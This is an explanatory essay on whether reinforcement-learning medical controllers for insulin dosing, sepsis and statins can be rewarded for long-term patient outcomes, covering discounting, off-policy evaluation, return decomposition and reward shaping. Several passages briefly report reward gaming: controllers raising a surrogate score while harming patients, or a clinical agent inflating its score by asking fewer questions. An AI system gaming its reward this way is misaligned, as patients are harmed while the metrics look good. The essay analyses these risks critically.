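# Can a learned medical controller be rewarded for long-term patient outcomes?

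## What a medical controller is rewarded for and how far ahead it looks

A learned medical controller is a computer program that repeatedly observes a patient and chooses or recommends a treatment, using a rule learned from data. Most of these programs use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program receives a numerical reward after each decision and adjusts its choices to maximize the total reward. The method seems to suit medicine because, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, treatment is a sequence of decisions, each of which affects both the patient's later health and the options that remain.

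Many of the outcomes patients want from treatment come late, such as survival, the ability to live independently, and kidneys that still work in twenty years. But training requires rewards tied to particular decisions, and medical records often end long before these outcomes are known.

### Three controllers with different clocks

How much this mismatch matters depends on how often the controller acts. Controllers act especially often in insulin pumps for type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023), of the company Diabeloop, trained controllers for such a pump in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*. A sensor reports the patient's glucose every 5 minutes, and after each reading the controller sets an insulin rate between 0 and 10 units an hour. The aim is to keep glucose between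 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, but the damage to small blood vessels that makes diabetes so harmful builds up over years.

In sepsis, an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure, and doctors must decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski et al., 2018) introduced the AI Clinician, a program that advises on both. For every 4-hour block, it picks one of five dose levels for each treatment, which makes 25 possible actions. The 4-hour block has since become common. Of the 13 sepsis studies listed in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025), 10 use only that block length.

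Preventive treatment works over an even longer timescale. *Optimizing long term disease prevention with reinforcement learning* (2025) introduced Duramax, a system that learned from more than 3.6 million months of treatment records to recommend lipid-modifying drugs, such as statins. A system like this makes a recommendation every few months, when the patient returns for a blood test or a new prescription, but the heart attack it is meant to prevent may be ten years away.

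### States, actions, rewards and values

The same terms describe all three. The *state* is the information about the patient at the moment of decision. For the Diabeloop pump, this is the past hour of glucose and insulin data, estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate that have yet to take effect, the patient's total daily insulin and the time of day. The *action* is the treatment the controller selects. A *policy*, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of choosing action a in state s.

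The *reward* is the number that scores each step, and the controller's designers have to choose it. *Beyond Prediction*, a survey by Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), describes the usual practice as a mixture of short-term rewards based on severity scores and long-term rewards for survival or recovery time. The simplest of the pump's candidate rewards is only short-term. It is given whenever glucose is in range, so maximising it means maximising time in range. The AI Clinician used only a long-term reward. It received nothing until the end of each recorded stay, and then +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission or −100 if not.

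Designers keep some requirements out of the reward. When the pump's software forecasts dangerously low glucose, a fixed rule stops all insulin, whatever rate the controller has chosen. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against expressing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because gains elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

The quantity to maximise is the *discounted return*, the sum of all later rewards with a weight that shrinks at every step:

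Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A *value function* gives the average return. V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s] is the average from state s onwards under a given policy, and Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a] is the same average when the first treatment is a. Q-learning methods, which are widely used, estimate Q during training, and the finished controller picks the treatment with the highest estimate.

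A game-playing program can estimate Q by trying moves and losing. Nobody can do that with vasopressors, so most medical work relies on *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from records of what clinicians or an older device did and what happened next. *Off-policy evaluation* then uses records to estimate how patients would have fared under the new policy. One common estimator, weighted importance sampling, takes a weighted average of the returns Gᵢ that the recorded patients obtained:

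estimated value = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is a product over all of patient i's decisions. Each factor is the probability that the new policy would have given the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that the clinicians would have given it. Patients whose care resembled the new policy therefore get nearly all the weight. The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², is roughly the number of patients who still contribute. Gottesman and colleagues found that it was only a few dozen for one sepsis policy and a cohort of 3,855 patients.

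### How far a discount factor reaches

A reward k steps in the future has weight γᵏ. The weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is called the *effective horizon* and is counted in steps. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that discounting is equivalent to assuming the process continues to the next decision with probability γ and otherwise stops for good. Under that assumption, 1/(1 − γ) is the average number of decisions before the process ends.

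Beolet and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100 steps of 5 minutes, or about 8 hours. They justify this as close to the longest time over which a meal or an insulin dose affects glucose, so the horizon is based on how long the drug acts rather than on the course of the disease. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review, describes another insulin controller with a similar approach, in which the discount factors reflect the individual's pharmacological characteristics. Its designers evaluated it on virtual patients.

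Beyond the horizon the weights collapse. At γ = 0.99, a reward 24 hours away (288 steps) keeps between 5 and 6 per cent of its weight, and a reward a week away keeps less than two billionths. Ten years of 5-minute steps, leaving out leap days, come to 10 × 365 × 288 = 1,051,200. For an event at that distance to keep half its weight, γ to the power 1,051,200 must equal one half, which gives

1 − γ ≈ ln 2 / 1,051,200 ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻⁷

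or γ ≈ 0.99999934. The same calculation for the slower controllers, with a step of three months for the statin adviser, produces very different numbers.

| Controller | Step | Effective horizon at γ = 0.99 | Steps in 10 years | 1 − γ that leaves half the weight at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | 5 minutes | about 8 hours | 1,051,200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sepsis adviser | 4 hours | about 17 days | 21,900 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
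| Statin adviser | 3 months | 25 years | 40 | 0.017 |

The statin adviser can use an ordinary discount factor, γ, and still give a heart attack ten years away two-thirds of its weight. A value of γ therefore has no clinical meaning without the length of the step. Sun and Tang trained sepsis controllers with γ = 0.99 on steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, using records of up to 80 hours. Over 80 hours, the reward for survival shrinks to about 45 per cent of its weight with 1-hour steps but only to 90 per cent with 8-hour steps. They scored the finished policies with γ = 1, which removes this difference from the evaluation but not from the training.

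The AI Clinician shows one way to reward a distant outcome. Its records cover at most 72 hours, or 18 steps, and training gives the reward for 90-day survival at the end of the record instead of on day 90. The reward therefore keeps about 83 per cent of its weight at the first decision. If it were given on day 90, 540 steps after that decision, it would keep less than half of one per cent. This works because the hospital's data include the later deaths and the controller stops making decisions after three days, whereas an insulin pump keeps making them for the whole ten years.

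### Why a larger discount factor is not enough

Setting the discount factor to 0.99999934 is easy and makes distant rewards count, but it doesn't change what is rewarded. The pump's reward depends only on the current glucose value, so a longer horizon adds more glucose-based rewards and still leaves out kidney failure. A designer would have to add a term for it to the reward, and the patient records would have to run long enough to contain cases.

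Even if both conditions hold, learning becomes harder as γ approaches 1. If a pump earns 1 for every step in range and the patient is always in range, the value of the patient's state at γ = 0.99 is 100. A poor dose that puts the patient out of range for one step lowers that value by 1, or one part in a hundred. At the ten-year setting, the value is about 1.5 million and the same dose still lowers it by 1, so the estimate of Q has to be accurate to better than one part in a million to distinguish the good dose from the poor one. Computation also slows down. The standard update for value functions guarantees only that each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ, so halving the error can take about a million sweeps, compared with 69 at γ = 0.99.

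It is also hard to tell which decisions deserve credit for a long-term outcome. Over ten years, an insulin pump makes a million dosing decisions for a patient, who at the end either has kidney failure or does not. Diet, smoking, other drugs and luck affect that outcome considerably, while almost any single dose has next to no effect. A controller would need data from a very large number of such patients to learn which pattern of dosing mattered.

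Off-policy evaluation has a related problem, because more frequent decisions leave less evidence about each policy. A new policy that names one treatment at each step and agrees with the clinicians nine times out of ten, independently each time, would match the complete record of 15 per cent of patients after 18 decisions. After 100 decisions, which take 8 hours on a pump, it would match fewer than 3 in 100,000. When Sun and Tang divided the same intensive-care stays into steps of different lengths, effective sample sizes reached more than 350 with 8-hour steps but only about 80 with 1-hour steps.

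Making decisions less often eases all of these problems. A program that sets a patient's glucose target once a year makes only ten decisions in ten years, so an ordinary discount factor γ still gives substantial weight to outcomes at the end of that period. However, a clinician or another program must then choose the doses.

### Three questions and four proposals

Whether a controller can be rewarded for long-term outcomes involves three questions: whether designers can write the long-term outcome into the reward, whether anyone can estimate how that outcome depends on treatment, and whether the resulting policy helps patients.

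A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The AI Clinician shows that the answer to the first is yes for 90-day survival, because its reward depends only on that outcome. Whether hospital records reveal which doses caused patients to survive is much less certain, because the sickest patients receive different treatment and also die more often, a distortion known as confounding. *Optimizing long term disease prevention with reinforcement learning* reports evidence on this second question for Duramax. In an independent cohort with more than 29.7 million months of treatment, Duramax had an estimated policy value of 93, against 68 for clinicians, and cardiovascular risk was 6 per cent lower when clinicians' decisions agreed with the program's. Those figures are reliable only if the analysis adjusted well for differences between patients. They also come from people whom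 Duramax never advised, so they do not answer the third question.

Zhao draws similar distinctions in a "ladder" of six kinds of evidence. The first is whether the state, actions and reward make clinical sense. The next three are checks on what the data can reveal, estimates of the policy's value, and stress tests. Prospective studies and monitoring after launch come only after these. Zhao sees the recurring error as treating a high score on historical data as evidence of better care. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) identifies a similar problem in programs that gather information over several turns before committing to an action. Such a program can raise its average score by asking fewer questions or choosing a broadly aggressive action, without learning the clinical procedure that the score should encourage.

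In the position paper *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025) argue that reward engineering is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical time series. Healthcare has no natural equivalent of a game's score, so people must craft, validate and interpret the reward. The three researchers want the field to benchmark and publish this work and credit it as research in its own right. In *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize critical-care studies in which the choice of measurements and weights is largely ad hoc. Zhao agrees that there is a bottleneck and adds that part of it is a matter of values, since the weights in a composite reward embed judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs. Zhao argues that if small changes to the weights yield very different policies, the results reveal a problem with the reward specification and do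 not identify the best policy.

This argument is persuasive for outcomes that arrive within days or weeks, but probably too narrow for later ones. Even with a flawless reward for kidney function in ten years, an insulin pump's controller would have to learn which of a million decisions affected the outcome, using very few complete records.

Researchers have proposed four ways of dealing with late outcomes. The most direct is to reward the long-term outcome itself, even if it is late and rare. The second is to reward surrogates, which are earlier measurements, such as blood glucose, that predict the outcome, provided they still predict it when treatment targets them. The third is to learn the goal from the choices and preferences of clinicians and patients instead of writing it by hand. The fourth is to split the task, so that a fast controller pursues a short-term goal it can achieve while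 clinicians or a slower controller manage the long term.

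## The case for rewarding the long-term outcome itself

Researchers who favor rewarding the outcome directly worry that any substitute for health can improve while health gets worse. A controller trained on a substitute will find whatever treatment raises it, including treatment that harms the patient. If the reward is survival, then by definition more patients survive under a policy with a higher true return.

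Sepsis suits this argument because doctors disagree about which short-term goals could stand in for survival. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) defends the AI Clinician's survival reward against critics who favoured short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. It argues that nobody knows which blood pressure is best and that the right target probably differs between patients and over time. It also cites trials in which aiming for better blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation led to worse survival. Its case is weakest on blood pressure, since it also reports that trials of different pressure targets found no difference in deaths. But that finding still counts against rewarding blood pressure, because a controller could raise it without reducing deaths. If the reward is survival,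 designers don't have to settle these disputes in advance.

More recently, *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward. It used the records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to train controllers that choose hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. Both the pain-only policy and the joint policy were penalised for reported pain, but the joint policy was also penalised for death up to 30 days after discharge. The penalty for a death was ten times that for the worst possible pain in every hour of the stay. In the stays held back for testing, mortality was higher where doctors' doses resembled the pain-only policy's (a rank correlation of 0.119) and lower where they resembled the joint policy's (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. The pain-only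 policy gave them more opioids, while the joint policy gave them fewer opioids and more propofol, a sedative.

We would expect this result if the argument is correct, but the same pattern could appear even if opioids harmed nobody. If doctors give more opioids to patients who are already dying, a controller penalised for deaths learns to recommend fewer, and the treatment survivors received then resembles its advice. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings associations and list this kind of confounding as a limitation.

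### How a final reward reaches earlier decisions

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes the AI Clinician's kind of reward, which is zero at every step except the last, as a widely used baseline. Such a reward can still guide the first dose, because the program works backwards. It scores each treatment by the value of the state that follows:

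Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the treatments a′ available there. Researchers call this calculation a *backup*.

Take a patient with two treatment decisions, a reward of +100 for survival or −100 for death, and γ = 0.99. The numbers are invented. If the patient is stable at the second decision, the best treatment gives a 90 per cent chance of survival, so the state is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. If the patient is unstable, the best treatment gives an even chance, so the state is worth 0. At the first decision, an early vasopressor leads to the stable state 80 per cent of the time and extra fluid does so 50 per cent of the time. Neither treatment earns anything immediately, but the backup separates them:

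Q(vasopressor) = 0.99 × (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 0) ≈ 63.4

Q(fluid) = 0.99 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0) = 39.6

Longer records need more rounds of backups because each round carries the result back one decision. The AI Clinician's patient records had about 14 decisions each, so the final reward reaches the first decision after about 14 rounds.

### Which decision deserves the credit

The backup's accuracy depends on its probabilities, which are hard to estimate when each patient supplies a single result. Suppose a different first dose would cut mortality from 22.5 to 21.5 per cent. A randomised trial would need about 27,000 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In hospital records, doses are not randomised, and each patient also received many later doses that could have affected survival.

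Rewarding survival alone creates a *credit-assignment problem*. Xu and colleagues point out that a robust patient may survive poor care while a very ill one may die despite the best care, and they warn that a program trained on deaths alone can end up with "superstitious learning". In their experiments, the mortality-only reward produced the lowest return in both the sepsis and the ventilation task. They also object that using a later outcome brings hindsight into training, but this is less convincing, because every reward comes after the decision it scores, and the finished controller never sees the outcome when it chooses a dose. Xu and colleagues still use mortality to judge whether a reward has produced a good policy, so they agree with the AI Clinician's designers that survival matters but disagree about where to use it.

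Discounting can also misplace credit. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) explains that actions close to a reward receive a stronger signal than distant ones, whether or not they contributed more. The effect is mild for the AI Clinician, where the first of 14 decisions in a typical record still receives about 87 per cent of the final reward.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that delay causes problems for the two standard ways of learning values. For methods that learn through gradual backups, the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps of delay. Methods that average complete returns avoid this, but a delayed reward can make their averages noisy for exponentially many states. A program can avoid the first problem by tabulating how often each treatment leads from one state to another and computing the values from the table, as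 the AI Clinician does, but it still needs enough patients to fill the table.

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, list sparse rewards among the recurring failures of reinforcement learning in healthcare. They therefore reward a controller for bringing a chronic disease under control quickly, which happens much sooner than the complications it is meant to prevent would appear.

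### Return decomposition

RUDDER keeps the late outcome but moves parts of its reward to earlier steps, a method called *return decomposition*. A neural network reads a patient's record, or any other sequence of decisions, and predicts the final return after every step. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction:

r̃ₜ = Ĝₜ − Ĝₜ₋₁

Suppose the forecast for a sepsis patient, on the scale from −100 to +100, starts at 55. It rises to 60 after the first treatment, falls to 20 after the second, rises to 70 after the third and reaches 100 when the patient survives. The changes are +5, −40, +50 and +30, which add up to 45. Adding the starting value of 55, which goes to the first step, gives the original reward of 100.

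Redistribution leaves each patient's total reward unchanged, so every policy keeps the same average return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy is therefore the same for the original and redistributed rewards, provided returns are undiscounted. Under an ideal redistribution, the expected reward at each step equals the change in Q since the previous decision. The program then has no later reward to predict, so it can learn Q by averaging immediate rewards. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than methods based on gradual backups. It also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly where rewards came late.

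The formulas in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) show that the redistributed rewards add up to the network's last forecast, so in practice their total can differ from the true outcome. The network may also predict survival from the patient's latest condition alone. The reward then goes to the step at which the improvement shows instead of to the dose that caused it. RUDDER's designers reduce this problem by giving the network the changes between successive states instead of the states themselves.

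*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two other ways to divide the return among steps. One fits a reward to every step so that the sum matches the final return, and the other gives every step an equal share. Equal shares are simple, but they give a surviving patient's worst treatment as much credit as the best.

Return decomposition helps less in medicine than in games. RUDDER's network trains only on completed episodes, so a pump rewarded for kidney function in ten years would still need ten-year records, and redistributing the reward adds no new outcomes to them. Forecasts also change for reasons other than the effects of treatment. If a doctor starts a vasopressor because the patient looks worse than the chart suggests, the survival forecast drops at that step and the drug receives a negative reward. The original reward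 would also wrongly penalize the drug.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, published in 2018, used its survival reward to learn a complete treatment policy. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, describes the design. The program groups patients into 750 states by their vital signs, laboratory results and other data. Policy iteration then selects one of the 25 dose combinations for each state. It computes the value of every state under the current policy, switches each state to the treatment with the highest Q, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

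Wighton announced the result for Imperial College London in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. The data covered 96,000 patients in 130 American intensive-care units, with 48 variables for each patient. Most of these patients belonged to a second database used only for validation, although the announcement described the program as having learned from nearly all of them. Komorowski and colleagues report 80,257 patients in that database, which leaves about 16,000 for training and internal testing. At 14 decisions per patient, that gives fewer than 230,000 decisions, or about 12 for each of the 18,750 combinations of state and treatment if spread evenly.

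*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* reports that the program's choices had a reliably higher estimated value than the clinicians' choices, and that mortality in the validation cohort was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the program's policy. When the doses differed, doctors had on average given more fluid and less vasopressor than the program advised. Wighton writes that the program matched or beat the doctors 98 per cent of the time. This figure cannot count patients who fared better, because no doctor had treated anyone on the program's advice.

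The claimed benefit is large enough to doubt. If survival earns +100 and death −100, a survival probability of p gives a value of 200p − 100, ignoring discounting. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, the values reported on the original data ranged from 80 to 90, which correspond to mortality of 5 to 10 per cent. Mortality in the records was 22.5 per cent. Better doses of fluid and vasopressor would therefore have to prevent more than half of all deaths, yet trials of different blood-pressure targets in the same disease had found no difference in mortality.

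Part of the excess probably comes from how the policy was selected. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) explains that the designers repeated the training 500 times on different splits of the data and kept the policy that scored best on its test set. The best of 500 noisy scores is likely to be too high. There is also little evidence for many of the individual recommendations. Although the designers excluded rarely used treatments, in 237 of the 750 states the program recommended a treatment that doctors had chosen no more than 5 per cent of the time.

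Komorowski and colleagues presented the system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and called for prospective trials.

### Duramax and prevention over years

Duramax applies the same approach to cardiovascular disease. Its developers used Hong Kong public healthcare records from 2004 to 2019, with 62,870 patients for development and 454,361 from other districts for validation. *Optimizing long term disease prevention with reinforcement learning* reports treatment months that average about five years per patient, which is far longer than a stay in intensive care but much shorter than the decades over which people take statins.

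Each step runs from one lipid test to the next. A patient is in one of 400 states, which combine 200 levels of estimated cardiovascular risk with whether the patient has already used lipid drugs. The available treatments are 214 drugs and combinations. The developers counted how often each treatment led from one state to another, dropped transitions that occurred fewer than 20 times, and ran policy iteration with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

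At the end of a patient's record, Duramax receives a large reward if the patient stays free of cardiovascular disease (heart disease, stroke, peripheral artery disease or heart failure) for the next year, and a large penalty otherwise. Each drug along the way carries a small penalty for possible side effects. The reward therefore determines how much medication is justified to prevent a heart attack. The developers chose the penalties by hand after looking at the resulting policies, and a larger penalty per drug would make Duramax prescribe less.

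The reward also gives little credit for delaying a stroke. A stroke after two lipid tests receives 98 per cent of the full penalty, and one after ten tests receives 90 per cent, although the second patient may have had many more healthy years. Rewarding each healthy year would correct this.

Duramax had an estimated value of 93, compared with 68 for the clinicians. The developers also scored a policy that never prescribes, at 10, and one that picks drugs at random, at 57. Random prescribing scored oddly close to ordinary care. The scores may partly reflect which patients received drugs, as well as what the drugs did for them.

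Patients whose doctors agreed with Duramax had a 6 per cent lower cardiovascular risk, but this is an association and has a similar weakness. Patients who accept preventive drugs may also smoke less or keep more appointments. The developers tried to limit this bias by comparing patients with similar estimated risk, but a risk score leaves out some of what doctors and patients know.

Duramax differs most from doctors when a patient is not yet taking a lipid drug. Doctors started treatment in 4 per cent of these patients, whereas Duramax would start it in 48 per cent, usually with a low dose of simvastatin. The records show how the additional patients fared without the drug, but how they would have fared with it must be inferred from the few similar patients whom doctors did treat, and doctors probably had reasons for choosing those patients. The developers suggest that concern about side effects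 may explain why doctors treated so few. If so, many patients might decline the drug or soon stop taking it.

A long-term outcome can also be included in the reward but have little influence. Sun, Bee and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on records from Singapore. They gave a weight of 1 to control of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months, 2 to dangerously low glucose, and 4 to complications or death by the final visit. Their discount factor was 0.9. If a patient comes every three months for six years, discounting reduces the last term to about 9 per cent of its original weight when calculated from the first visit. A complication then counts for 0.35, compared with 1 for the next HbA1c result.

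### Letting a disease model supply the long term

An older approach calculates long-term outcomes instead of waiting for them. Decision analysts build a model of the disease from cohort studies and trials, then compute the treatment plan that gives patients the most quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. The reward is added up year by year, so delaying a heart attack increases the total. The model specifies how each treatment changes the risk, so there is no need to infer from individual histories which treatment deserves credit for an outcome.

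A simplified calculation shows how such a plan sets the time to start a statin. Suppose a heart attack loses the patient 5 QALYs, the drug cuts the yearly risk by a quarter, and taking it has a burden of 0.003 QALYs a year. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, treatment gains 0.02 × 0.25 × 5 = 0.025 QALYs a year, well above its burden. At a risk of 0.2 per cent it gains only 0.0025, which is less than the burden, so the patient should wait. A full model repeats this comparison at every age, working back from the end of life with the same kind of backup as the AI Clinician.

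*Interpretable Policies in Hypertension Treatment Planning* (Garcia, Steimle and colleagues, 2021) used this approach for blood-pressure drugs in a modelled population of 66.5 million. Some of its plans were restricted so that treatment never becomes less intensive as a patient's health worsens, which makes them easier for doctors to accept. These plans still saved over 3,246 QALYs per 100,000 patients compared with clinical guidelines, or about 12 days of healthy life per patient. It would be very hard for a controller learning from recorded deaths and strokes to detect a difference that small. However, the benefit was calculated by the model, so it is only as accurate as the model's risks and treatment effects.

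Assumptions about adherence can shift the best time to start treatment by years. *Optimal Timing of Statin Initiation for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* accounts for the many patients who stop taking their pills or skip doses. In its model, only about 25 per cent of patients remain highly adherent in the long run, and patients with imperfect adherence should start statins 5 to 7 years later than those who take every dose. Adherence matters for Duramax too, because its developers excluded every patient with a prescription that covered only a small part of the time between two tests, and so probably removed many of the people who took their drugs irregularly.

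A reward can use QALYs without measuring long-term outcomes. Oh, Lee and Park (2022), in *Precision Medicine for Hypertension Patients with Type 2 Diabetes via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on the records of 14,934 Korean patients, with a reward equal to the monetary value of a QALY score minus the cost of the drugs. They calculate the score from the patient's next state and lower it for complications, age, years with the disease, blood pressure and body-mass index. A fall in blood pressure therefore earns a reward immediately, whether or not it later prevents a stroke. Patients whose treatment agreed more closely with the controller had fewer complications, but Oh and colleagues wrongly treat this association as proof of benefit.

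Disease models work best for treatments whose lifetime effects researchers have already studied. *Lifetime effects and cost-effectiveness of standard and higher-intensity statin therapy*, a British simulation, projects that standard treatment adds 0.28 to 1.10 QALYs per person, depending on age, sex, medical history and risk. A statin adviser can use such projections directly, since both the model and the adviser work with prescriptions and timescales of years. An insulin pump would need a model that connects a change in one 5-minute dose with kidney failure decades later. In practice, the model has to link the two through an intermediate measure, such as average glucose.

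## The case for rewarding short-term measures that predict the outcome

Doctors judge whether an HIV drug works by measuring the viral load, which is the amount of virus in the blood, and counting CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Both change within months, long before most of the deaths they help to predict. Researchers who favour short-term rewards would similarly reward controllers based on early measurements that help to predict long-term outcomes, because the outcomes themselves come too late and too rarely to train on.

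Short-term measures can provide considerably more information than the final outcome alone. A sepsis record with 14 decisions contains one survival result but up to 13 changes in the patient's condition from one decision to the next.

### Common short-term rewards

The insulin pump's time-in-range reward is among the simplest:

r = 1 if glucose is between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, otherwise 0

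A glucose risk index replaces this all-or-nothing rule with a penalty that grows as glucose moves away from a safe level, so a reading of 40 gets a larger penalty than a reading of 65.

Other rewards combine several measurements. Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, trained a controller to choose HIV drugs. They used the records of 32,960 patients, with measurements about every six months, and the reward

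r = −0.7 log V + 0.6 log C − 0.2 M

Here V is the viral load, C is the CD4 count and M is the number of mutations in the patient's virus. When tests can no longer detect the virus, a bonus of 5 replaces the first term. Mutations can make the virus resistant to drugs, so the last term reflects how many treatments are likely to work later. The designers still had to choose how to weight each measurement, and their weights make the bonus for undetectable virus equal to the penalty for 25 mutations.

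For sepsis, Parbhoo and colleagues used a predicted risk of death, on the advice of clinical colleagues. A model trained on separate patients estimates the probability p of dying in hospital, and the penalty for each 4-hour step is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The penalty is 0 at a risk of 50 per cent and −1.39 at 20 per cent. A negative penalty counts as a gain, so each further step at a 20 per cent risk improves the total even if the patient gets no better. This caused no problem here because the program always planned five steps ahead, so every plan had the same length. If stays varied in length, the same penalty would favour long ones.

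Rewarding changes instead of levels avoids this problem. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, did so with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates six organ systems and adds the ratings to a total between 0 and 24. Higher scores are worse. Each 4-hour step earns

r = 0.6 × (SOFA now − SOFA at the next step)

and the last step earns +24 if the patient is alive after 90 days or −24 if not. The final reward dominates this mixture. A patient who improves from the average score of 6.3 to 0 adds less than 4 to the total, whereas the difference between survival and death is 48. Xu and colleagues criticise mixed rewards for this imbalance, because the final reward can drown out the short-term ones that designers added to help learning.

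Wu and colleagues estimate that 97.8 per cent of patients would survive under their best policy, compared with 83.3 per cent under the clinicians. That would mean preventing 87 per cent of deaths, which is not believable. They obtained the figure by estimating the policy's return from old records and then looking up the survival rate of recorded patients with similar returns. They also used the same reward for every controller they compared, so the experiment does not show whether the mixture was a good choice.

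### Potential-based shaping

Adding short-term rewards to a final one usually changes which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of addition does not. The designer chooses a *potential*, Φ(s), which is a number for how promising each state looks, and adds the following term to the reward at every step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a record with n decisions, the discounted additions are

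[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the designer also gives every final state a potential of zero, the additions sum to −Φ(s₀). The starting state does not depend on the controller, so this sum is the same for every policy and their ranking does not change.

The earlier sepsis example has two treatment decisions, and the patient is either stable or unstable after the first. Suppose the potential is 50 at the start, 80 if the patient is stable, 0 if unstable and 0 at the end, with no discounting. The additions to the reward are then +30 followed by −80 for a patient who becomes stable, and −50 followed by 0 for one who becomes unstable. Both pairs add up to −50, but the first treatment now has an immediate result, +30 or −50, and the program can learn from it without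 waiting for the final reward to propagate back to the first decision.

An ideal potential would equal the true value of each state under the best policy. The best treatment would then have an expected reward of zero at every step, and any worse treatment would have a negative one, so the program would need to look only one step ahead. Nobody has such a potential before training, but a rough guess gives part of the benefit. A poor guess slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

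The shaping theorem has a condition that matters in medicine. As Xu and colleagues point out, the underlying reward must already define the ideal behaviour. Shaping a time-in-range reward preserves the best policy for time in range, but kidney failure is still not part of the reward. Shaping can therefore speed up slow learning, but it does not add an outcome that the reward leaves out.

The final potential must also be zero, and in practice it often isn't. The SOFA part of Wu and colleagues' reward resembles shaping with Φ = −0.6 × SOFA, but the potential doesn't return to zero at the end. Ignoring discounting, lowering the final SOFA score by one point adds 0.6 to the total reward, while survival instead of death adds 48. The best policy under this reward would therefore give up to 1.25 percentage points of survival to lower the final SOFA score by one point. This distortion is small, but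 different doses of fluid and vasopressor may not change survival by much more.

### Potentials written by language models

Xu and colleagues use the same formula for a different purpose in medR, their system for designing rewards. They remove survival from the reward and have a language model write the potential.

The system gives the model statistics on every measurement in the records, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with deaths and with treatments. The model picks the measurements that matter most and gives a reason for each. It repeats this selection, and a vote decides the final list, which clinicians check. For sepsis, the list was SOFA, blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, and two blood tests, lactate and base excess.

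The model then writes 20 candidate reward functions as code. Each scores the chosen measurements by how close they are to healthy values, gives older readings less weight, and lowers the potential as the stay goes on. It also subtracts a penalty for treatment, so that a controller cannot raise its reward by masking a patient's decline with large doses.

Three scores, all computed from existing records, decide which candidate to use:

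- **Survival:** how strongly a patient's total reward correlates with survival and a stable SOFA score.
- **Confidence:** whether total rewards are lower for patients whose measurements are out of date.
- **Competence:** how strongly the total correlates with improvement after subtracting the size of the doses.

The system rules out any candidate that another matches or beats on all three scores, then picks the remaining one closest to the best possible combination. As written, the survival score gives credit for the time a patient's SOFA score stays within two points of its value on admission. Oddly, this withholds credit when a patient improves by more than two points, as well as when a patient gets worse by more than that.

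Because medR has no outcome reward underneath, its return reduces to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) − λ Σ γᵗC(aₜ)

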